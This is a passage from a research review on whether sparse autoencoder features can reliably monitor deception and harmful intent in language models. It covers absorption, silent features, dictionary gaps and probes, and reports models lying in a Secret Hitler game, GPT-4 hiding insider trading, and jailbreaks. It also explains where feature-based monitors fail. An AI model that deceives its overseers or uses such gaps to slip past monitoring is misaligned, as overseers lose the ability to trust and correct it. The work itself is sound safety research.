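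Suppose an activation is a single number, with lies at 1 and 3 and honest answers at 2. Any feature that fires at both 1 and 3 must also fire at 2, so a single feature either misses some lies or raises false alarms on every honest answer. Two features, one firing below 1.5 and the other above 2.5, catch all the lies without false alarms if the developer treats either one firing as an alarm. Zhang and colleagues mainly analyse groups of features that must all fire together, which would not help here because no number is both below 1.5 and above 2.5. Accurate monitoring of a concept with this shape requires that it be split across features, and the developer has to find all of them.

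### SAE designs that reduce absorption

Several newer designs reduce the training reward for absorption. In a *Matryoshka SAE*, each nested part of the dictionary must rebuild the activation without the rest. The smallest part can't rely on specific features outside it, so training gives less reward for gaps in its general features.

Jin and colleagues keep an ordinary dictionary and add a penalty called C²R. The usual sparsity rules apply to one token at a time, where absorption always gets a smaller penalty. C²R is computed over a whole batch of tokens. For each feature, it finds the feature with the most similar direction, takes the square root of the sum of each one's squared values over the batch, and adds the two results. It multiplies this total by the squared cosine between the two directions, so that features with unrelated directions are not penalized.

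In the text with 20 ordinary S words and 5 occurrences of "short", all directions now have length 1, so the absorbing "short" feature has a value of √2 instead of 1. The sum is √25 + √5, or about 7.2, for the separate dictionary and √20 + √10, or about 7.6, for the absorbing dictionary. The separate features are perpendicular, so their penalty is zero. The absorbing features have a squared cosine of 0.5, so their penalty is about 3.8. The separate dictionary now has both the lower sum and the lower penalty, which reverses the earlier order of preference.

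The measured absorption rates fell by roughly two thirds or more:

| Model | Standard SAE | With C²R | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (average of five runs) | 19.1% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Jin and colleagues write that C²R achieves the lowest absorption in these tests, but the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption on two of the three models. They criticize Matryoshka SAEs for rebuilding activations less faithfully, but the difference is small. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.960 and C²R scored 0.963, where 1 means that the model's predictions are unchanged when it runs on the rebuilt activations. For monitoring, nearly halving the remaining absorption seems worth the small loss in faithfulness.

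When Jin and colleagues doubled the strength of the penalty, absorption on Gemma-2-2B fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the faithfulness score also fell, from 0.963 to 0.952. Their mathematical argument that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they examined.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the dictionary in *Tree SAE*. Each specific feature can have a general feature as its parent, and the SAE sets the specific feature to zero whenever the parent is silent. If "short" has "starts with S" as its parent, it can't fire in the parent's place. In tests on the small language model GPT-2, Tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than top-k SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. But many of their features never fired, and the parents are learned during training, so "deception" may not become the parent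 of every form of deception.

A parent can also satisfy the rule by firing where it shouldn't. In one Tree SAE, a feature for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". A feature for party names therefore passed the usual test for being its child, which requires only that the parent fire whenever the child does. If a deception feature behaved like this, a threshold of zero would give the developer false alarms, and a higher threshold might miss the weak responses that partial absorption leaves.

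All of these absorption rates come from the first-letter task, where the concept has an exact definition and thousands of labelled examples. The designs reduce absorption on that task, but how much they would help with deception is unknown. Measuring that in the same way would require a reliable probe for deception.

### Features that match a concept and never fire

Absorption tests on language models rely on probes, because nobody knows a language model's true concepts. Bal avoided the need for probes by auditing SAEs on a small network whose underlying quantities were known. The network had to compress 32 quantities into eight numbers, and it represented 22 of the quantities and dropped the other 10. Bal trained top-k SAEs with 128 features on the compressed numbers and matched each quantity to the feature with the closest direction. Researchers commonly count a quantity as recovered if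 the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each quantity alone 500 times and recorded whether the matching feature fired.

In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching features never fired, even though their cosines were above 0.9999. In an SAE that Bal deliberately degraded, 17 of the 22 never fired. According to the abstract, these 17 passed the 0.90 cosine threshold, but the detailed results identify only one that did, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the 17 are therefore just poor matches in a degraded SAE. The 2 failures in the well-trained SAE are more worrying, because they would look nearly perfect to anyone who checked only directions.

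Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings meant to make the results exactly repeatable. The good SAE again had 2 silent matches out of 22. In the degraded SAE, 18 features now met the threshold, and 3 of those never fired. The degraded SAE's configuration had earlier recovered only about a tenth of the quantities, so its figures are a poor guide to what another training run would produce.

The failures in the good SAE come from the pairs of quantities that point in opposite directions, which saves space in the network when the two rarely occur together. A feature that points in the direction of one quantity, A, fires only for A and not for the other, B. The standard match score ignores the sign, so it counts the feature as a nearly perfect match for both. Better training doesn't help, because it only aligns the feature more exactly with the axis that A and B share, and the feature still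 can't respond to B.

The same feature could still steer B, because steering uses only the feature's direction, while monitoring depends on the encoder. In one pair, Bal set the feature's value below zero, which the SAE can never do, and B's output moved 310 times as much as the other outputs on average.

This result may partly reflect how Bal matched features to quantities. The good SAE rebuilt activations well, and since feature values can't be negative, it must have used some other feature or combination of features when B was present. The dictionary may contain a feature that points in B's direction and fires for B, but that the matching rule passed over because the feature for A was very slightly closer to the axis. In that case the dictionary could be used to monitor B, and the mistake was labeling the wrong feature as B. Either way, checking whether the labeled feature fires when B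 is present would catch the error and takes little compute.

In the degraded SAE, some features also failed to fire because their activations were not among the k largest. Whether a feature near the cutoff fires can depend on rounding. On Windows, Bal counted 4 silent features among 19 matches instead of 3 among 18, because tiny numerical differences pushed one more feature across the cutoff.

Bal ran a similar audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy, law and beekeeping, each with eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Since the true directions were unknown, Bal estimated them from the prompts and lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a matching feature, and 1 of those 7 features (14%) never fired on its concept. With so few features, the true rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 58%. Silence is also weaker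 evidence here than in the small network, because a feature that stays silent on eight prompts could still have a hit rate of up to 31%, while 500 silent trials limit it to about 0.6%.

One feature in the GPT-2 dictionary was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Three others were each the closest match for four or five. Someone who labelled features by their closest concept could have given each of these features any of several names.

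This is one independent researcher's work on a tiny network and a small sample from an old language model. Bal tested only one SAE of each kind after the retraining and presented the quantities one at a time, which leaves out the interference that many simultaneous concepts would cause. The rates shouldn't be applied to large models. But the mechanism is simple arithmetic and could occur in any SAE whose values can't be negative if the model stores two concepts in opposite directions.

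### Features that other features hold down

A feature can also be silent because other active features push it below its threshold, even though the input would otherwise activate it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* distinguishes these suppressed features from those the input would not activate anyway. A list of active features omits both kinds, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In experiments on five open models, some suppressed features had a causal effect on whether the model behaved safely.

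A feature's silence can therefore weaken a safety claim. A developer who has found a feature that helps the model behave safely would want evidence that it fires when needed, and a monitor that looks only for alarming features would not notice if it failed to fire.

### What a test of a feature's silence should include

A developer who cites "the deception feature never fires" as evidence must show that the feature would have fired if the model had been deceiving. Bal ranks the available evidence. Matching directions shows where a feature points. Presenting the concept shows whether the feature fires, and ablating the feature in those cases shows whether the model's output depends on it.

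A test that took the failures above into account would have these parts:

- **Cases chosen by concept.** The developer collects examples of deception without looking at the feature, sorts them by type, and reports a separate hit rate for each. To show with 95% confidence that the feature misses fewer than 5% of one type, the developer needs 59 independent examples with no miss. Twenty types would take about 1,200 examples.
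- **Comparison with a probe.** A probe trained on the same activations finds cases that the feature misses although the information is present. The developer should train and test it on separate examples.
- **A search for the features that took over.** For each missed case, the developer ablates other features to see which of them carries the concept, adds those to the monitor and treats any firing as an alarm. A new set of examples is then needed to measure the hit rate of the combined monitor.
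- **Realistic surroundings.** The examples should include long sessions with many other things going on, since absorption appears only when the specific concept is present, and in a top-k SAE a feature can lose its place to unrelated ones.
- **Values below the threshold.** The encoder's score before the cutoff shows whether a silent feature narrowly failed to fire or was nowhere near firing.
- **A fixed version.** The result applies to one SAE, one threshold and one version of the model. Bal recommends repeating the test whenever the SAE is retrained, and the same reasoning applies to the model.

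A developer can't identify absorbing features from similar directions alone. In the Gemma SAEs, most absorbing features had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Activations in that model have about 2,300 dimensions, so about 130 features in a dictionary of 16,000 would exceed 0.05 even if their directions were random. Adding every feature above 0.05 to the monitor would cause many false alarms, so the developer needs ablation to pick out the ones that matter.

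Sometimes the probe detects deception in a missed case but ablation finds no feature that carries it. The model may not be using the information that the probe reads, or the concept may lie in a part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. In the second case, no combination of the dictionary's features can monitor the concept.

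## What a feature dictionary leaves out

Some concepts that a model represents have no feature in the dictionary, and the model may also compute partly with the residual, the part of its activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Larger dictionaries have features for more concepts, but some of the residual seems to stay about the same size however large the dictionary gets.

### Why rules over features miss both

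A rule such as "no feature labelled deception fires" covers only features in the dictionary. If a model has a concept of quietly weakening its own tests but the dictionary has no feature for it, the rule can hold even when that concept is active.

A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". A developer could write a rule about the pair, but would first have to discover that the two features together represent New York City.

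The residual is a harder problem because it can change while every feature value stays the same. Suppose an activation has 2,300 numbers, about as many as in Gemma-2-2B, and 60 features fire. Each of those 60 values is a weighted sum of the 2,300 numbers plus an offset, so keeping it fixed imposes one linear condition. Sixty conditions leave at least 2,240 independent directions in which the activation can move without changing these values. The silent features also stay silent if the move is too small to bring any of them to its threshold.

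An activation can change without changing the value of any feature. The rebuilt activation then stays the same, and the whole change goes into the residual. Any rule based on features therefore gives the same result, although the model's next layer receives a different input. A larger dictionary has more inactive features near their thresholds, so it allows only smaller changes of this kind. But some remain possible as long as fewer features are active than the activation has dimensions, which sparsity guarantees. How much these changes affect the model's behaviour is an empirical question.

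### Which concepts had features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their three dictionaries covered families of known concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features with the highest values on the last token. Sonnet labelled each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists barely qualified if it added "especially Richard Feynman" and did not qualify otherwise.

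Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, since the search would have missed a borough's feature if it ranked below the top five or had a poor label.

Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. Chemical elements mentioned often almost always had features, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The researchers tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts of each of four types: elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest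 dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its even-chance frequency was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens.

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. The harmful intent in the earlier example, which occurred on one token in ten billion, would need about ten billion, more than 800 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion.

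The rule comes from concrete nouns that a text search can count, so it may not hold for abstract concepts. Deception in general is a common subject in ordinary text and is likely to have features. The rule is more worrying for specific forms of deception that people rarely write about, such as a model pretending to be bad at a task so that its developers will not restrict it. The SAEs' training text also contained no dialogue in the format people use with Claude, so concepts that matter mainly in such conversations were less likely to get features.

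Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They estimated that with existing methods, getting all of them in all layers would take much more computing power than training Claude had. In the version of the paper posted in May 2026, they describe their set of features as incomplete and say they have no rigorous way to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

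### What larger and newer dictionaries change

Larger dictionaries fill some gaps. The dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million features contained a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the dictionary of 1 million. But some of the extra capacity goes into splitting concepts that already had features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The share of dead features, which didn't fire on any of the ten million sample tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. As a result, the largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

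Increasing an SAE's size alone probably cannot eliminate the residual. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that as SAEs grow, the reconstruction error falls towards a nonzero constant. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what makes up this error in published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix to predict the residual from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. They call the part that the matrix predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*.

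A missing feature produces linear error, meaning error that a matrix can compute from the activation. If the model stores a concept along a direction the dictionary doesn't cover, the reconstruction error always contains the activation's component along that direction. Nonlinear error has to come from something else, such as a dependence on several concepts at once that no fixed direction captures.

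About half of the residual was linear error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they learn features that smaller ones lack. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active features per token held fixed, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. In the other layers tested, it fell somewhat with size.

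Nonlinear error also behaved differently in other tests. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder for a language model to describe. Putting either kind of error back into the rebuilt activation improved the original model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size, so the model uses the nonlinear part too. That experiment measured average prediction, and it is unknown whether deception or any other particular concept depends on nonlinear error.

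Two attempts to reduce nonlinear error had limited success. A slower, more accurate way of choosing which features fire cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Feature values from earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. Letting more features fire on each token does reduce nonlinear error, but gives reviewers more features to examine. If the number of active features stays fixed, larger dictionaries will therefore probably have features for more concepts but still leave some of the residual.

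Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well an SAE performs on tasks people care about. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness as an open problem in the field and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

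### A bound on loss through the dictionary

To test how much the residual matters, a developer can remove it by replacing a layer's activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then run the rest of the model as usual and see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues left the residual in place when they steered features, so their results do not show that the features alone are enough.

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used this substitution to derive a bound on a model's average loss. They call the model that runs on rebuilt activations a *proxy*. Loss here is the average number of bits of surprise per token, so a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. They first mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess, which keeps the loss finite. The bound is:

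R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δ·η

- R(M) is the original model's average loss on new text.
- R(proxy) is the loss of a proxy restricted to a calibrated pool of features. The pool contains every feature that was among the 64 strongest on at least one token of a calibration text.
- ε is the reconstruction gap, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and an unrestricted proxy that may use the whole dictionary.
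- η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the most by which two models' losses can differ on one input.

The proof has two steps. First, on any input, the original model's loss is at most the unrestricted proxy's loss plus the difference between the two losses, which averages ε. Second, the restricted and unrestricted proxies behave identically unless the input needs a feature outside the pool, in which case their losses differ by at most Δ.

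For Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 30, the bound is 6.21 + 0.92 + 17.0 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits, while the model's own loss is 5.29. The bound counts the damage from reconstruction about twice, because that damage raises the proxy's loss and also appears as ε. Allowing for a test sample of only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens each raises the bound to 7.92.

The last term depends heavily on the amount of calibration text. With 280,000 tokens, a quarter of the test inputs needed a feature outside the pool and the penalty was about 4 bits. With 2.24 million tokens, the penalty was 0.05 bits.

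The main results for all three models, in bits, come from smaller test samples of 2,000 to 5,000 sequences:

| Model | Model's own loss | Proxy's loss | Bound through the SAE | Loss of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, which is an easy standard to meet. They also computed a stricter version that holds for every pool of the same size at once. Its values of 13.96, 16.91 and 16.46 bits also meet the standard, though only narrowly for the two larger models. Testing the original models directly gave much tighter bounds of 7.62, 6.34 and 5.59 bits. They acknowledge this and explain that they aim to test whether the SAE preserves the model's predictions.

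The bound through the SAE varied little by layer in GPT-2 Small but a lot in Llama-3-8B. At Llama's layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the sum of the three terms was between 17.05 and 26.29 bits, so no amount of test data could bring the bound below a uniform guess. At layer 4, the proxy and the original model had the same most likely next token less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. The test's limit of 64 features per token may be part of the problem, because the developers of these SAEs designed them to use 192. Templeton and colleagues chose Claude's middle layer because they expected abstract features there, but in Llama the middle layers were among those that failed.

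### What the bound does not cover

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude the question of whether people can interpret individual features. In one experiment they shuffled the features, assigning each value to a different feature's direction, and the reconstruction gap grew substantially. They note that the gap might also grow for a dictionary nobody could interpret.

The average loss also barely constrains rare events. If Llama sabotaged its work in one sequence in a million and had the worst possible loss on those sequences, the average would rise by only 0.000017 bits, while the bound is 2.6 bits above the measured loss. Its loss on those sequences might not even be high, because loss measures how well the model predicts text, not whether it causes harm.

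One of their experiments illustrates how little the average loss depends on rare features. They removed from Llama's pool every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 13% of the dictionary. About 89% of the test inputs then needed at least one feature outside the pool, but the proxy's average loss changed by only 0.0001 bits. The bound rose above the loss of a uniform guess, because the penalty treats each of those inputs as maximally damaged. But this penalty covers only features that are in the dictionary and missing from the pool. A concept with no feature in the dictionary affects the bound only through the reconstruction gap, and so only as far as it changes average predictions.

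The bound also applies only to text like the test data, English web pages. It stayed informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when they replaced all of them. An agent's long sessions of code and tool output may differ from web pages in ways that neither test covers.

A developer could apply the same substitution to a model organism that commits sabotage. If the sabotage continued at its usual rate on activations rebuilt from the features, the features at that layer would carry enough information to produce it. If it stopped, the residual might have been essential, or the model might have become less capable. Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 63% to 58% with the layer-30 proxy and to 27% with the layer-4 proxy. Guessing would score 25%.

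### Detecting harmful intent with features and with probes

Average loss shows little about a specific concept, but researchers can test for one directly if they have labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test for harmful intent. They tried to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, including when the user had disguised the request with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

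The researchers built about 4,000 training examples from harmful requests and ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned some requests into harmless lookalikes, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A separate test set of 3,850 prompts used other sources and unfamiliar jailbreaks, such as a role-play in which the model is an "evil confidant". They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to classify the unfamiliar prompts more accurately, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

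The ordinary probe did better than the SAE features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well, although the best one came close to the probe in some tests after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat data. Classifiers that combined around 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half of that gap.

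The researchers also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which omit the residual, instead of on the original activations. On familiar test data, its AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than the original probe's. On unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower, so the new probe ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the original. After further training on chat data, the gap was still 0.039. A developer who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it kept nearly everything relevant to harmful intent.

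Smith and colleagues list several possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The dictionary may lack some necessary directions. It may also represent misleading patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so that using few features gives no protection against them. They suspect a mixture of these. This experiment and negative results elsewhere led the team to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

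Around the same time, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), after testing SAE-based classifiers on a wide range of classification tasks. These classifiers sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement, even in difficult conditions that the researchers had expected to favour SAEs.

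*False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes for malicious requests that scored 99% to 100% on familiar data but caught at most 30% of one unfamiliar set of harmful requests and at most 42% of another. One probe caught none of the first set and 1% of the second. The study raises the possibility that such probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because AUROC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, while a hit rate also depends on the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. It also reports that probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two models derived from it, but flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The DeepMind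 researchers had trained on jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, and had removed formatting differences that a probe could have used to tell them apart. Their AUROC of 0.999 is therefore good evidence that the activations contained the information the SAE partly lost, but not that a probe would work at a fixed threshold in deployment.

### Features as a way to find unknown concepts

The most common reply to these negative results is that classifying a known concept is the wrong test for an SAE. Nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but an SAE might reveal one to a developer. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, one of the researchers agreed that this use remained promising. The experiment had tested the more ambitious hope that SAEs would completely break activations down into clear concepts.

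The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tested whether relying on few concepts helps a classifier generalize, not whether the SAE was missing anything. In Marks's view, even a perfect SAE might give no advantage to a classifier that uses only a few of its features. This is a fair objection to the comparison with sparse classifiers, but a weaker one to the result for reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept and still did worse than on the original activations.

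Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the model may have its own concept that only resembles harmful intent. A feature for that concept might have a correlation of 0.98 with the researchers' labels and still do badly in their test, yet be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing features on how well they predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. If this is right, the feature is informative but its label is slightly wrong, and a safety claim about "harmful intent" would have the same error.

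Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for discovery. One of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two sets without detecting intent. The team fixed the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws just as well with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scores highest.

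A dictionary that has missed a thousand features can still be useful for discovery if it reveals one real feature that a developer did not expect. But finding that no dangerous feature fires supports a safety claim only if the dictionary has a feature for every danger that matters. Marks acknowledged that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards such exhaustive checking, and thought they should lower their expectations considerably. Marks had never relied on exhaustive checking, and expected that if interpretability was going to be useful at all, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful.

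Marks also thought that finding unanticipated problems accounted for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. Most of the rest would come from overseeing a known kind of reasoning for which nobody can collect clean examples, such as telling a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's. Features might help because a person can read their labels and choose which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues used this method to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of professions without labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases.

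The frequency limit that Templeton and colleagues measured also makes it harder to discover unknown concepts, because the ones that matter most for safety may be very rare in ordinary text. Training the SAE on data from the setting of interest can help, as it did when the DeepMind team used chat data, but choosing that data requires some idea of where the unknown concept would appear.

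## Features labelled as deception, tested on models that lie

Smith and colleagues looked for features that detect a user's harmful intent. A claim such as "the deception feature never fires" needs a different test, in which a model lies and researchers check whether the features labelled as deception fire. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *The Secret Agenda*, and most of those features did not fire.

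### A game that rewards lying

The researchers adapted their game from Secret Hitler, a board game in which players secretly belong to rival parties. The model receives one long prompt containing the rules and a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds. It plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. In round six, two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and it then writes a speech. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. Lying may win the model a game that it would probably lose by answering honestly, and anyone can check whether it lied.

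All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once. Gemma 2, for example, claimed to be a Liberal who shared the others' commitment to open governance. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before its speech that it could lie because the system had no way to check. All six models that played a nonpolitical version about snails and slugs also lied at least once. Models sometimes told the truth, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it belonged to the Liars in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars.

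These results are weak evidence of how often models lie. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in two of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The prompt also opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies were not spontaneous. DeLeeuw and colleagues, who had no budget for computing, call the findings preliminary. But the game produced enough clear lies for a test of features.

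### The features that stayed silent

For the internal measurements, the researchers used GemmaScope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", then checked whether the matching features fired on the lies. Four were silent on most of them:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
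- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

The second label describes the game almost exactly, since the model was making a false statement in a political speech. Only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. Its firing may have little to do with lying, because the game is about hidden roles and the feature might fire just as much on an honest speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues report neither a comparison with honest speeches nor firing rates for any of the five features.

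The researchers also tested the deception features on some reports that GPT-4 had written in an earlier experiment, where it played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. The features were mostly inactive on these too. Gemma was only reading another model's lies, so this part of the test could not have identified a feature that tracks Gemma's own lying.

The game has a similar limit because, as Grosse noted, lying in a game that the user asked for is not a cause for alarm. A feature that tracked real attempts to deceive a developer might correctly stay inactive during the game. The result is therefore evidence against these four labels, but it does not show that Gemma has no feature for deceiving its overseers.

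### Steering the lies and steering bananas

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lies. They used a dashboard from the company Goodfire that turns features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the snail version of the game, they adjusted more than 100 features with labels related to deception, lying, scheming or identity. Llama still claimed to be a Snail. When they adjusted the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods", Llama lied at both ends of the scale. Sometimes the wording of the lie changed, and sometimes the output broke down into repetitions such as "I am is".

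The dashboard did work on other features. When the researchers turned down one labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", Llama stopped mentioning bananas. That label names a topic, and the researchers measured whether the topic appeared in the output. Turning down the topic of deception should likewise make the model talk less about deception, but a competent lie doesn't mention deception.

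There were three partial exceptions. Turning three features down to the minimum at the same time occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Only one feature, "People falling for deception or trickery", could make Llama lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. The second exception shows a problem with choosing features by label, because nobody looking for an honesty control would have picked a feature for articles and linking words.

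The researchers suggest that the labels may be wrong or that lying may depend on many features at once. They also consider that some features may support both lying and coherent play, so that switching them off stops the model from playing coherently as well as from lying.

### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

A feature that responds to text about deception differs from one that responds when the model itself is deceiving someone. The two can come apart in either direction:

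| Situation | Is the text about deception? | Is the model deceiving? |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarizes a fraud trial | Yes | No |
| The model claims to be a Liberal while holding the role of Fascist Leader | No | Yes |
| The model writes out a plan to lie, then lies | Yes | Yes |
| The model correctly names the capital of France | No | No |

A monitor built on a feature for text about deception would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the lie in the second. It might catch the third, but so would a person who read the model's reasoning. Templeton and colleagues had already distinguished knowing about lies from telling them. The Secret Agenda suggests that features with "deception" in their labels mostly represent knowledge about lies.

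When features are labelled from their most active passages, the label "deception" is likely to reflect text about deception rather than the model's own lies. In most public SAEs, those passages come from ordinary text that people wrote, which includes many sentences about betrayal, fraud and false promises. A feature that responds to these sentences will get the label "deception". The model is only reading this text, so its own lies cannot be among the examples.

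Suppose an SAE did have a feature that fired whenever the model lied, and a labelling model saw it fire on the Secret Agenda speeches. The passages would contain lines such as "I am a Liberal", but the labelling model could not tell from a short passage that the line is false, because the lying model's role appears much earlier in the prompt. It would probably write a label like "declarations of political allegiance". Scoring the label would not expose the mistake, since the scoring model reads the same kind of passage. A developer who searched the labels for "deception" would then find the features for text about deception and miss the one that fires when the model lies.

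A better search for deception features would keep the words the same and change whether they are true. A researcher could run the game twice, once with the model as a Liberal and once as the Fascist Leader, and compare the features on the sentence "I am a Liberal". Any feature that responded only to the words would have about the same value both times. Features that differed would be candidates, but some might respond to the assigned role rather than the lie, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with other roles and other lies.

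### Unlabelled features in the insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran an analysis that did not use the labels. They built 149 prompts from the insider-trading scenario and sorted the replies of a compressed Llama 70B model into those that made the illegal trade, those that found the trade but did not make it, and refusals. They then kept the features whose average values differed most between trading and refusing. They did this for two SAEs, one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for the 70B model, each with about 65,000 features. In two-dimensional plots, trading and refusing formed separate clusters for both SAEs.

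The researchers conclude that features taken together may help assess risk even where individual labels fail. But the top features in the 8B model may simply separate the replies by format. Their labels include "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", and a reply that places an order contains a quantity and a trading command, which a refusal lacks. The prompts also varied in wording, and some wordings may have made trading more likely.

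The sorting also concerns whether the model traded, not whether it later lied about the trade. The researchers used the same 149 prompts to choose the features and draw the plots, so nobody knows how well the separation would hold on new prompts.

### Choosing features by their effect

Another way to avoid misleading labels is to choose features by how they change the model's behaviour. Steering the 112 "deception features" in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* changed whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revealed a secret word. But the researchers had already used labels to narrow the candidates. They traced the influence of prompt words such as "hidden" and "confidential" through the network, and steered only features whose existing labels concerned secrecy, concealment or negation.

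The resulting list reflects that first step. Dozens of its entries are labelled simply "secret", and only two labels contain the word "deception". One feature appears three times under slightly different names, so the list has fewer than 112 distinct features.

The steering was strong. To raise a feature, the researchers added five times its current value, and to lower it they subtracted five times its current value, which leaves minus four times the original. That goes far beyond switching the feature off. The researchers then tested the ten features that fired on the most prompts:

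- Lowering all ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it.
- Raising all ten made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it.
- Raising them also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

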